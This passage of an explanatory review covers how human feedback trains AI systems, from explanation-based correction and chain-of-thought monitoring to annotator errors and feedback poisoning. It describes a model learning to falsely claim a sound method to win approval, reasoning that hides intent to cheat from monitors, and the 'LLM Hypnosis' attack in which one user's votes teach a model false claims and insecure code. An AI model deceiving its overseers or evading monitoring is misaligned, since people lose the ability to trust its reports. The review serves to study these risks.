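3. Show a person the predicted label and highlight the parts of the example that mattered most. A tool called LIME finds these by making many altered copies of the example, recording what the classifier predicts for each, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the predictions.
4. If the label is wrong, the person gives the right one. If the label is right but the highlights are wrong, the person marks the parts that should not count.
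5. For each marked part, make one or more copies of the example with the same label but with that part changed. Add them to the training data and start again.

If the person marked colour on the large red box, CAIPI would add a large blue box with the label "yes". The colour-only rule has a loss of 0.69 on the new box, and the size-only rule 0.13. Peng and colleagues built extra comparisons in much the same way, by swapping the features that people hadn't mentioned. But their participants had to explain their own choices, whereas someone using CAIPI only has to notice a highlight in the wrong place.

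Teso and Kersting added misleading patches to a dataset of clothing photographs. Without corrections, the classifier labelled 48 per cent of the test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training image as a correction raised this to 82 per cent, and adding five raised it to 86 per cent, about the same as the gradient penalty (85 per cent). A program made the corrections without error for all of the tens of thousands of training images, which no person would do.

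Whether the corrections work also depends on the model. In another experiment, they had little effect on a standard classifier, which could keep using the wrong rule alongside the right one, but they worked on a version designed to use few features.

A wrong readout is a more serious problem. Ross and colleagues built a dataset by joining measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours. When they removed the flower measurements from the test data, accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent, so the classifier had been relying on them. LIME nevertheless identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, so someone checking that readout would have found nothing to correct.

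Input gradients did reveal the flowers, but they can also miss features a network relies on, because they measure only the effect of small changes. If a network's output jumps somewhere between blue and red, its gradient could be near zero at both colours even though the output depends entirely on colour.

### Marking the steps that mattered

*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) applied the same idea to a reward model for simulated robots. A person compares two clips and marks the time steps that mattered for the choice. The marks record the person's reasons rather than a judgement of the model's explanation, which the person never sees. The training loss then uses the marks to correct that explanation.

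The readout is the reward model's saliency, a measure of how sensitive the reward is to what happens at each step. To calculate it, Karalus adds a little random noise to the input 16 times, averages the gradients, and sums their absolute values within each step. If sₜ is the saliency of step t, and eₜ is 1 if the person marked that step and 0 if not, the loss for a clip is essentially

annotation loss = −Σₜ [ eₜ log σ(sₜ) + (1 − eₜ) log(1 − σ(sₜ)) ]

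A step with a saliency of 2 adds 0.13 to this loss if the person marked it and 2.13 if they didn't. Saliency is a sum of absolute values, so it can't be negative. In the formula as printed, σ(sₜ) therefore never falls below 0.5, and even a step with zero saliency adds 0.69. The loss still pushes saliency up on marked steps and down on the others. Karalus adds this loss to the comparison loss with a weight of 0.25, along with a penalty that favours explanations with few important steps.

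This fixes a weakness in Nayak and colleagues' method, where one head could predict people's tags while the other set the reward without using them. Here the saliency comes from the reward itself, so the reward has to depend on the marked steps to fit the marks. But the marks only show when something important happened, so a reward model could become sensitive to the moment when a robot grasps a box and still respond to the box's colour.

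Karalus trained three walking and running robots with 700 comparisons each and averaged the results over ten runs. The marks raised the average reward during training for all three, but the improvement was clear only for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The robots reached the same reward in the long run with or without the marks, so the benefit was faster learning. When Karalus simulated five kinds of human error, the marks still helped or at least did no harm. The baseline had neither the marks nor the penalty for too many important steps, so the penalty may account for some of the gain.

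A program gave all the feedback. It chose the better clip using the true reward, and it marked steps by applying another gradient-based method to a policy that could already do the task. A human annotator has neither the true reward nor such a policy. Because the simulated marks and the saliency they were correcting both came from gradient-based methods, the marks probably matched the saliency better than a person's would.

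### The argument for rewarding approved explanations

Readouts work best when people can recognise the inputs. Ross and colleagues caution that gradients are hard to interpret when the inputs are single pixels, or the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Most people who use a chatbot will judge what it writes rather than a readout.

A developer could reward the chatbot whenever people approve of its written explanation, hoping that it will then choose doses in ways they approve of. This would work if three things were true:

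1. The text reflects the computation that produced the answer.
2. People can tell a sound explanation from a persuasive one.
3. Both of these remain true while training rewards approval.

Researchers at OpenAI have had some success with feedback on written reasoning in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues found that a process reward model, trained on people's labels for each step, picked out correct solutions better than an outcome reward model. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. People with limited time also became better at checking these solutions. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for wrong solutions that looked right, people became worse at checking its work.

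Neither project depended on the explanation matching how the model reached its answer. A mathematical argument's validity doesn't depend on how the model produced it, so people can judge the argument by itself. The nurse's objection, however, concerns where the dose came from. "I took it from the letter" could be an excellent justification for the dose even if the chatbot chose it some other way.

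### Whether the text reflects the computation

Researchers call a written explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They often test this by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method. Their prompts contained cues such as example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. These cues influenced the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

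Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, seem to explain their answers more faithfully than other models. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, did substantially better. However, the comparison used only one set of multiple-choice questions and one kind of hint, which tests whether a model goes along with the user. Other research reviewed in the paper found that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

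Which text a person reads may also matter. The main hypothesis of *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is that when a model follows a misleading hint, the hint appears more often in the model's working than in the answer the user sees. If so, a nurse who asks the chatbot where a dose came from and reads only the reply is judging the less informative text.

The reasoning a model writes out can also mislead. The same paper cites researchers who examined models' internal activity and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning. Every step of such reasoning could be true without having contributed to the answer. Written explanations are therefore faithful some of the time, but a reader usually cannot tell whether a particular one is.

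### Whether people can judge the text

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can see which steps of a model's working influenced later ones. They used simple arithmetic problems and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. To find the true influences, they deleted one sentence of the working at a time, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and used another language model to judge whether its meaning had changed. Then they showed 80 people, all with university degrees, a later sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which would change the later sentence if deleted.

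The participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, a difference of about two correct answers over 50 questions. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

One question shows why the task was so hard. The problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model planned its next step instead of stating the distance. An earlier sentence that gave the distance looks like the obvious choice, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the distance was still in the problem.

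This example also suggests that the test is partly unfair to people. It counts a change in what the model writes next, even if the model would have used the same facts a sentence later. It also misses a fact that appears twice, because deleting either copy leaves the other. The participants may have been right that the model needed to know the distance. The experiment does show that people are poor at working out what a model's text depended on, which is similar to what the nurse has to do, but it doesn't show that they can't recognise a bad argument.

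People put a lot of weight on explanations. Teso and Kersting had 17 students watch a system learn to classify tiny images, in three sessions with identical predictions. The students knew the correct rule, which used the two top corners. Six of them believed the system had learned this rule when they saw no highlights explaining its predictions, 11 when the highlights settled on the two corners, and 2 when the highlights never settled there. The group was small, and the order in which people see explanations can also influence them. Still, such large differences suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation could lead people to trust a system much more than they should.

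### What happens when training rewards approval

Suppose the chatbot sometimes takes the dose from the letter and sometimes goes by what patients usually take. When it has used the letter, it writes this 90 per cent of the time. When it hasn't, it claims to have used the letter 30 per cent of the time. The nurse approves of every explanation that mentions the letter. If s is the share of doses that come from the letter, then

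chance of approval = 0.9 · s + 0.3 · (1 − s)

Using the letter raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points, so training favours it, as the developer hoped. But a false claim to have used the letter is rewarded as much as a true one, so training favours false claims too. If the chatbot starts making the false claim 90 per cent of the time, using the letter no longer raises the chance of approval. The explanations will then look much better than before, but training on them will no longer improve the method.

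The outcome depends on whether the chatbot learns faster to write a particular sentence or to read doses reliably, and writing the sentence is probably easier. A separate check on the dose would still favour using the letter, but the improvement would then come from the check, not from the nurse's verdict on the explanation. The same problem arises when models learn to persuade raters that wrong answers are right.

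### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Some developers have concluded that nobody should reward a model's step-by-step reasoning at all. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise against letting automated graders see this reasoning.

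The general reason is that developers want to use the reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and training teaches a model not to display whatever its graders penalise. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning may contain information that training rewards a model for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its reasoning that it means to cheat. Such a model is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. If graders penalised such statements, the model might stop writing them and still cheat.

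A drawback of the policy is that a grader that sees only the answer will give full reward to a correct dose that the chatbot reached by a bad method, even when the reasoning shows that method. The developer gives up a chance to correct the method in order to keep being able to notice it. That seems worthwhile when the reasoning is informative and rewarding it for graders' approval might make it less informative.

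OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of current leading models does not seem to make their behaviour much harder to predict from their reasoning. This is encouraging for training that rewards answers and actions, but it doesn't show that reasoning would stay as informative if people's approval of it became part of the reward.

Developers can break the policy by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes lapses at Anthropic. The company reported that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of reasoning texts to the reward function while it was training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reward could therefore have depended on the reasoning, but this does not establish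 that the models learned to hide anything.

The policy allows feedback on explanations that the chatbot gives to users. A developer could reward the reply to "Where did the dose come from?", leave the reasoning ungraded, and look for cases where the two don't match. But the same network produces both, so training on the replies might also change the reasoning.

Testing the explanation before rewarding it would be safer. If the chatbot writes that the dose came from the letter, the developer can change the letter to "three times a day" and ask for a new summary. If the summary still has "once a day", the explanation was false, however sensible it sounded. False claims to have used the letter would then receive no reward, and the nurse's approval would again favour the right method. Each test needs at least one more model run and reveals only influences that somebody thought to change.

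## Honest mistakes in human feedback

Testing a chatbot's explanations guards against its false claims, but the nurse can be wrong too. Sincere feedback can teach the chatbot the wrong things for four main reasons.

| Source of error | Example | What the chatbot may learn |
|---|---|---|
| The person doesn't know the outcome | A patient thanks the chatbot for a clear summary, unaware that the dose is wrong | To give wrong doses clearly |
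| The person doesn't know their own reasons | A nurse picks the longer summary because of its length, and says it is more accurate | To treat length as accuracy |
| The person is being polite | A patient who got no useful answer writes "thanks for trying" | To give useless answers |
| The person states a personal wish | Someone who asked for a pasta recipe says it should be vegan | To give everyone vegan recipes |

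The person who wants vegan pasta hasn't made a mistake. The developer makes one by applying the request to everybody.

### Random errors and shared errors

A reward model can learn to rank answers correctly even when many of the recorded choices are wrong at random. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.0. If a software fault then reverses 20 per cent of the choices at random, A wins 64 per cent of the recorded choices (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27), and the best-fitting score difference falls to 0.57. The reward model still scores A above B, but by a smaller margin.

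Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on the altered data. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average difference between the scores of the two outputs in a comparison halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong for a small reward model, and when 33 per cent were wrong for a larger one. Wu considers this damage hidden because developers usually monitor accuracy. But halving every score leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. A policy trained on the smaller scores would stay closer to its starting model, and a developer could correct for that by lowering the KL penalty.

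Which pairs are mislabelled matters more. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30 per cent of pairs with the clearest winner or the 30 per cent with the narrowest. Reversing the clear pairs changed the small reward model's ranking of 23 per cent of test pairs, while reversing the close pairs changed 40 per cent. People are probably most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so a test with uniformly random errors may understate their effect.

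Errors that people share don't average out. If most patients thank the chatbot for a clear summary that gives the wrong dose, asking more patients only makes the reward model more confident in its mistaken score.

### What people know about their own reasons

Much of the evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it.

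People also reported influences that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of the students said it had lowered at least one rating.

In another of the experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His accent and appearance were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found them irritating. They said these traits had made them dislike him, but it seems that disliking him had made them find the traits irritating. Similarly, a nurse who dislikes a summary because it gives the wrong dose might also write in a critique that it is badly organised, which would teach the reward model about a fault that doesn't exist.

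Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing how they reached it. Their explanations are therefore right when the real influence is easy to notice and a plausible cause. By this account, the nurse's remark about the aspirin is trustworthy. Reasons are least trustworthy when the real influence was length, position or formatting, because few people think of these as grounds for a preference. Unfortunately, reasons are supposed to rule out spurious features such as these.

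An inaccurate reason can still be useful. If the nurse picks a summary for its length but says it is more accurate, training on that reason still teaches the standard the nurse endorses, provided the summary really is more accurate. But if the two summaries are equally accurate, like the identical stockings, a method such as ReCouPLe, which ties the reward to the stated reason, would have to find a difference in accuracy that doesn't exist. It could fit the data by treating length as accuracy.

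These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary annotation. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to misreport, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The stockings were also identical, so there was no good reason for participants to find. A recent philosophy article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that people who read the stockings study as evidence against introspection are mistaken about what introspection should be expected to reveal.

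### Annotators who defend the answer they rejected

Choice-blindness experiments test the reasons people give for a choice by changing the choice after they have made it. In the original study, as Wu recounts it, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they hadn't made. In experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

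Wu repeated this with 50 people doing a standard annotation task. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, Wu showed them the selected answer by itself on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants did not report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer instead, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Other justifications described the answer originally chosen, so some people seem to have remembered their choice without noticing or mentioning the swap.

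This evidence concerns people's reasons, not their comparisons. The swaps came after the choice, so each recorded preference was the one the person had given. Real annotation platforms don't swap answers. The result also doesn't mean that 91 per cent of preferences are arbitrary.

The test also made swaps easy to miss. Participants could no longer see both answers, and many pairs may have been close in quality, since participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time. Some people may also have noticed swaps without reporting them, as nine participants who reported none during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

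The result is still a reason for caution when training on written reasons. People can write a fluent, specific justification for an answer they rejected, so the quality of a justification is poor evidence that it explains the choice. Keeping both answers on screen would at least let people write about the difference between them.

### When the order of errors affects feedback

People may also not realise how a model's earlier mistakes affect their judgement of its later ones. This matters for explanatory interactive learning, where a person corrects a model's explanations one after another. Earlier work by Nourani and colleagues suggested that people who see a system succeed first rely on it too much, while those who see it fail first underestimate it. But the participants in that study could not correct the system.

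*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box marked where an image classifier had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes.

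In the first experiment, 60 per cent of the classifier's boxes were correct in every group. Accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second for one group, fell from 80 to 40 for another, and stayed constant for a third. The quality of the corrections was almost identical, with participants' boxes covering an average of 75 or 76 per cent of the correct area in each group. The order of the errors had its clearest effect on difficult images with a wrong box. The corrections of people who saw most of the errors early overlapped with the classifier's box by 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the other two groups. Ratings of the classifier did not differ between groups, so participants seem not to have noticed the effect.

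The second experiment had two sessions, and participants believed that the classifier had been updated between them. The classifier's accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how much they agreed with it in the second, and only a tiny effect on the quality of their corrections.

Order therefore looks like a minor problem for this kind of task. Difficulty mattered far more. Average coverage in the first experiment fell from 88 per cent on easy images to 62 per cent on difficult ones. But a face has a definite location that people can check for themselves. A nurse judging whether a chatbot has weighed two risks sensibly has less evidence to check, and might rely more on whether the chatbot's earlier explanations were good.

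### The dispute over feedback in real chats

Most people who correct a chatbot are users who want a better answer, not annotators. They complain, rephrase a question or supply a missing fact. Developers could collect this feedback in enormous quantities, but researchers disagree about how much it helps.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, and most of it was negative. They excluded praise when testing how to use the content of feedback, partly because some users had praised models for complying with harmful requests.

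The researchers took 20,000 conversations with user complaints from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of improved answers, one based only on the original requests and one that also took the complaints into account. They then trained two 7B models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new answers to the original requests. They tested these models on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. A language model scored the results on both.

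| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, complaints hidden | MT-Bench, complaints shown | WildBench, complaints hidden | WildBench, complaints shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints improved three of the four MT-Bench scores but lowered all four WildBench scores, one by 20 points. The pattern was the same in the comparison with models trained on rewritten answers from random conversations. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess what users want but haven't said may make it follow clear requests less closely.

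Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They first removed feedback that expressed personal wishes. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan, a sensible correction in that conversation that shouldn't be applied to everyone who asks about pasta. A language model judged that 47.9 per cent of the feedback would improve the answer for other people too. A human reviewer checked a sample of these judgements and agreed with 86 per cent of them.

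They then had two models revise 1,000 answers that had received such feedback, once with the feedback and once without. They also showed the feedback to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged whether each revision had addressed it. The feedback raised the share of flaws fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26 to 53 per cent for a small one, Qwen3-8B.

An ordinary LLM judge missed this improvement. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, it more often preferred the one written without feedback. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the flaw, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge chose that revision 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one.

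### How both results can be right

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested, without any training, whether feedback helps a model repair the answer it was about. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on those repairs teaches a model to answer better the first time. A complaint could easily help with the repair without improving first answers. For example, "It should be vegan" improves the next recipe, but training the model to give that recipe in reply to "How do I make pasta?" makes its first answer worse for most people.

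Liu and colleagues did not filter out personal wishes, so if their conversations resembled the later ones, around half of the complaints may not have applied to other users. Their evaluation could also have hidden some of the benefit, because a language model gave the benchmark scores. No study has tested either explanation directly. The most useful experiment would train one model on feedback without personal wishes and another on all the feedback, then have people or an answer-checking program judge the results.

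The figures from real conversations also need caution. To check the automatic measure of whether a flaw was fixed, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people annotate 65 samples, two of which they excluded as unfamiliar. Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This appears to be agreement between the annotators and the automatic measure, not among the annotators. Kappa can be low despite fairly high raw agreement if nearly every case gets the same verdict, but 0.24 is still weak support for a measure on which the main results depend.

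The measure might fail on real feedback. A user who writes "that's wrong" doesn't say what would be right, so the model that checks the revision may be unable to tell whether the revision is right. That model also reads the feedback that one of the two revisions was written to satisfy, so it could favour that revision even if the underlying problem remains.

Errors in the measure would particularly distort the 34 and 54 per cent figures. If both revisions fixed the flaw in 70 of every 100 conversations, and the measure was wrong about one revision in ten, it would pass the revision made with feedback and wrongly fail the other in about six of those 70. For the large model, the researchers counted only 21 or 22 cases per 100 with that result, so more than a quarter of them would be false. In those false cases, the judge would not be wrong to prefer the other revision.

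The evidence from planted errors is stronger. The researchers had a model insert mistakes into good answers to difficult questions, for example by reversing cause and effect, and write feedback on them. Kappa was 0.81 on this data. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86 to 96 per cent. Where only feedback had led to a fix, the judge picked the fixed version in 55 per cent of 205 cases for the large model and 81 per cent of 574 cases for the small model. The blind spot therefore seems real, but the planted errors suggest it is smaller than the figures from real chats imply.

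The feedback on the planted errors came at three levels of detail. For the small model, saying how to fix the mistake (a correction) raised the success rate by about 32 points, identifying only the problem (a critique) raised it by 17, and saying only that the answer was wrong (a label) raised it by 10.

### Why an LLM judge misses what people notice

A judge that could not have found a mistake by itself may not recognise when someone else has fixed it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. Gemini picked the fixed version 88 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the same mistake without feedback, and 72 per cent of the time when it had needed the feedback. Revisions made without feedback also contained more changes of style, which may have made the judge more likely to pick them.

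People's feedback adds most when they know something the model doesn't, but an LLM judge is least likely to detect the improvement in those cases. A study that relies on LLM judges can therefore underestimate what people contributed. Giving the judge the feedback reduces that risk, but also indicates which revision to favour. Studies can avoid both problems by using tasks whose answers can be checked without an LLM judge.

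LLM judges can also be too easy to persuade. Wu asked language models to choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model gave in 91 per cent of the time. Replacing people with LLM judges would avoid human politeness, but a judge that can see users' opinions may repeat them.

### How thanks for failures can compound

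A few wrong labels in a large, fixed dataset do limited harm, but mistakes are more dangerous when a model keeps learning from its own conversations, because each one changes the attempts it learns from next. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated this in 127 runs lasting from six days to a year. Small language models attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted.

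Most runs used a simulated online shop and a model with 0.6 billion parameters. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose quickly and then lost most of the gain.

Kongsilp also trained a separate model to judge from simulated users' reactions whether they were satisfied. One user asked for men's loafers, and the shopping model bought nothing, but the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The satisfaction model gave this reaction its highest score, and the shopping model was then trained on the failed attempt. Three of five runs with this version of the satisfaction model collapsed after the first night, when they had learned from one to three such reactions.

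A little arithmetic shows why early mistakes are so costly. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed. If the reader accepts half of the successes and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the failures, then

share of failures among the lessons = 0.05 · (1 − s) / (0.05 · (1 − s) + 0.5 · s)

| Attempts that succeed | Lessons that are failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 13% | 40% |
| 2% | 83% |

The reader is equally accurate in every row, but a weak model produces more failures that the reader can accept by mistake. Learning from these accepted failures makes the model even weaker.

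Across 97 of the shopping runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. Kongsilp acknowledges that this correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The correlation also partly reflects differences between the judges, and it weakens to −0.61 without the runs that used the true outcome.

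The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs that relied on the separate reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or below. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or above, and the one that scored lower never learned anything.

The users in the shop knew whether a purchase was right. In a second setting, a customer-service benchmark, simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done the task, so they often sincerely thanked the agent for work that had failed. The reader interpreted their feedback correctly, but 80 per cent of the lessons it accepted were failures.

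After training on customers' thanks, the larger model in this setting, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4 per cent of test tasks, down from 23. This drop overstates the harm from using thanks, because training on the true outcome also reduced completion, from 23 to 13 per cent. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between 4 and 13 per cent could be due to chance. The contrast was much clearer on airline tasks, where training on thanks cut success from 25 to 2 per cent and training on true outcomes raised it from 28 to 35 per cent.

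These results come from a single author, Kongsilp, who used very small models and simulated users and designed the polite shoppers himself. The models also learned a narrow skill, mostly how to complete a purchase, and a collapsed model had stopped buying anything. A larger model with many skills might not fail so suddenly. But the distinction between the two kinds of thanks doesn't depend on model size. Even a better reader of feedback, which could learn that "thanks for trying" is a polite way to give up, can't get information from a reaction the customer never had.

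### Waiting for clear feedback

The most direct way to avoid being misled by polite reactions is to learn nothing from ambiguous ones. Kongsilp's third reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it wrongly classified 1 per cent of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8 per cent. The comparison favours the new reader, because its instructions included an example almost identical to the reaction that had caused the earlier collapse.

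Four of the five runs with this reader scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the runs that used the true outcome. But the models learned from only about two attempts a day, few of them failures, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined, and suggests limiting a run with true outcomes to learning from two attempts a day to test whether learning from so few is the cause. Abstaining looks like a good way to prevent a sudden collapse, but it hasn't been shown to keep a model improving.

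When people can't see the outcome, a developer needs another source of evidence. A returned product or a cancelled booking can reveal a failure that the customer had thanked the agent for, but only later. For the hospital chatbot, someone could check a sample of the doses in its summaries against the original letters. The patients' thanks would still be useful feedback on whether the summaries are easy to read, because patients can judge that themselves.

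Counting how many users make the same request would help a filter separate personal wishes from common ones. The filter that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used looks at each piece of feedback alone, and its instructions give "make it shorter" as an example of feedback to ignore. Ignoring that request is reasonable when one user makes it, but if most users do, the chatbot's answers are usually too long. The chatbot can still follow both kinds of request within the conversation.

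### Modelling reliability and asking for reasons

A developer can also estimate how reliable each person is and give more weight to the reliable ones, as with β in the previous methods for combining feedback. This works well for careless or random mistakes, but not for shared ones, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other and so look reliable. It can also penalise people whose preferences are unusual but sincere. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Wu, found that annotators' preferences diverged on over 30 per cent of examples for systematic reasons rather than random noise.

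One reliability score per person is too crude. A nurse with the letter open can judge well whether the summary gives the right dose, but may be a poor judge of whether a patient will understand it. The reverse may be true of the patient. The score should depend on both who the person is and what they could check. Estimating more scores takes more data, but a developer can get some of the benefit by asking each person only about things they are in a position to know.

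If Nisbett and Wilson are right, reasons are worth collecting when the difference between two answers is easy to notice and plausibly matters, such as a wrong fact or a missing warning. When two answers are nearly equal, people asked for reasons may just invent them. Letting them answer "no clear reason" would avoid this, and Basu and colleagues found in simulation that a similar option improved learning.

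Wu proposed asking people to state their criteria before they choose and checking their confidence and consistency, but did not test these measures. Stating criteria first would stop people from inventing them to fit a choice, though they might still apply them badly. For the hospital summaries, the nurse could first confirm the dose against the letter, then choose a summary with both on the screen and highlight the words that decided it. A second nurse could check the highlighted dose against the letter, but could not check a remark such as "it seems more professional" that way.

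## People who manipulate the feedback they give

Feedback is manipulative if someone chooses it for its effect on the system instead of giving their true judgement. A patient who votes for a chatbot's answer without knowing that the dose in it is wrong has made an honest mistake. In the training data, that vote looks identical to one from a person who knows the dose is wrong and votes for the answer anyway to manipulate the chatbot.

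A malicious user wants the system to do something that other people would reject, such as promoting one company's drug in every summary. A strategic rater has a legitimate view but overstates it to win a dispute over values. For example, a nurse who finds the summaries slightly too long might rate every long one as terrible, to outweigh colleagues who want more detail. A developer would want to discard the malicious user's feedback, but the nurse's real opinion should count, so there the developer would try to make exaggeration pointless.

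### What one user's votes can change

Security researchers call malicious manipulation of feedback "feedback poisoning". *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user, who can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't write the answers or edit the training data, could change a model for everybody. The researchers simulated this manipulator's feedback and mixed it with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. They then trained Zephyr, an open 7B chat model, on the mixture using KTO, a method that learns directly from upvotes and downvotes. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the manipulator. After training, the researchers asked the model new questions without the manipulator's instructions.

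| What the votes favoured | False or insecure option chosen, of two | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that a fictional animal exists | 65% (5% before) | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Little or no effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed. The code result is the most worrying, because the flaw appeared when the model was simply asked to write a program. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. Even when half of 10,000 examples came from the manipulator, only 16 per cent of the model's open answers were poisoned.

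More ordinary feedback gave little protection. With 100 manipulated examples about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. The number of manipulated examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't counteract the manipulated examples because it mostly concerns other subjects. If this is right, a popular chatbot isn't safe merely because it has many honest users. But a large service may collect millions of votes, and the experiment stopped at about 10,000.

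The training method also made a large difference. With DPO, the figure for the fictional animal was 11 per cent on two-option questions (it is unclear from the paper whether this is the rate or the increase) and 5 per cent on open ones. These effects are much smaller than the KTO results, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

These experiments show that one way of training has this weakness, but they don't show that a stranger could exploit it in a leading chatbot. The models were small, and commercial developers may filter votes or combine them with other data in ways the researchers could not examine. The changes appeared even without the manipulator's prompts, but the researchers didn't test whether they would survive later rounds of training. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of security threats, lists feedback poisoning among the risks to applications built on language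 models, which is a reason to prepare for it but not evidence of how often it happens.

### Exaggerating to win a dispute

Suppose five raters score a summary's tone as 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the developer uses the mean, 5.4. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 7, the mean rises to 6.0, closer to what that rater wants. The median stays at 5. Lying can also backfire when the developer uses the median. If the rater who gave 4 reported 10, the median would rise to 6, further from that rater's real view.

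The median limits the effect of exaggerated scores because it doesn't depend on how far the extreme scores are from the rest. But this also limits the influence of an honest person who knows something the others don't. If four nurses give a summary 8 out of 10 and a fifth, the only one who checked the letter, gives it 1 because the dose is wrong, the median is still 8.

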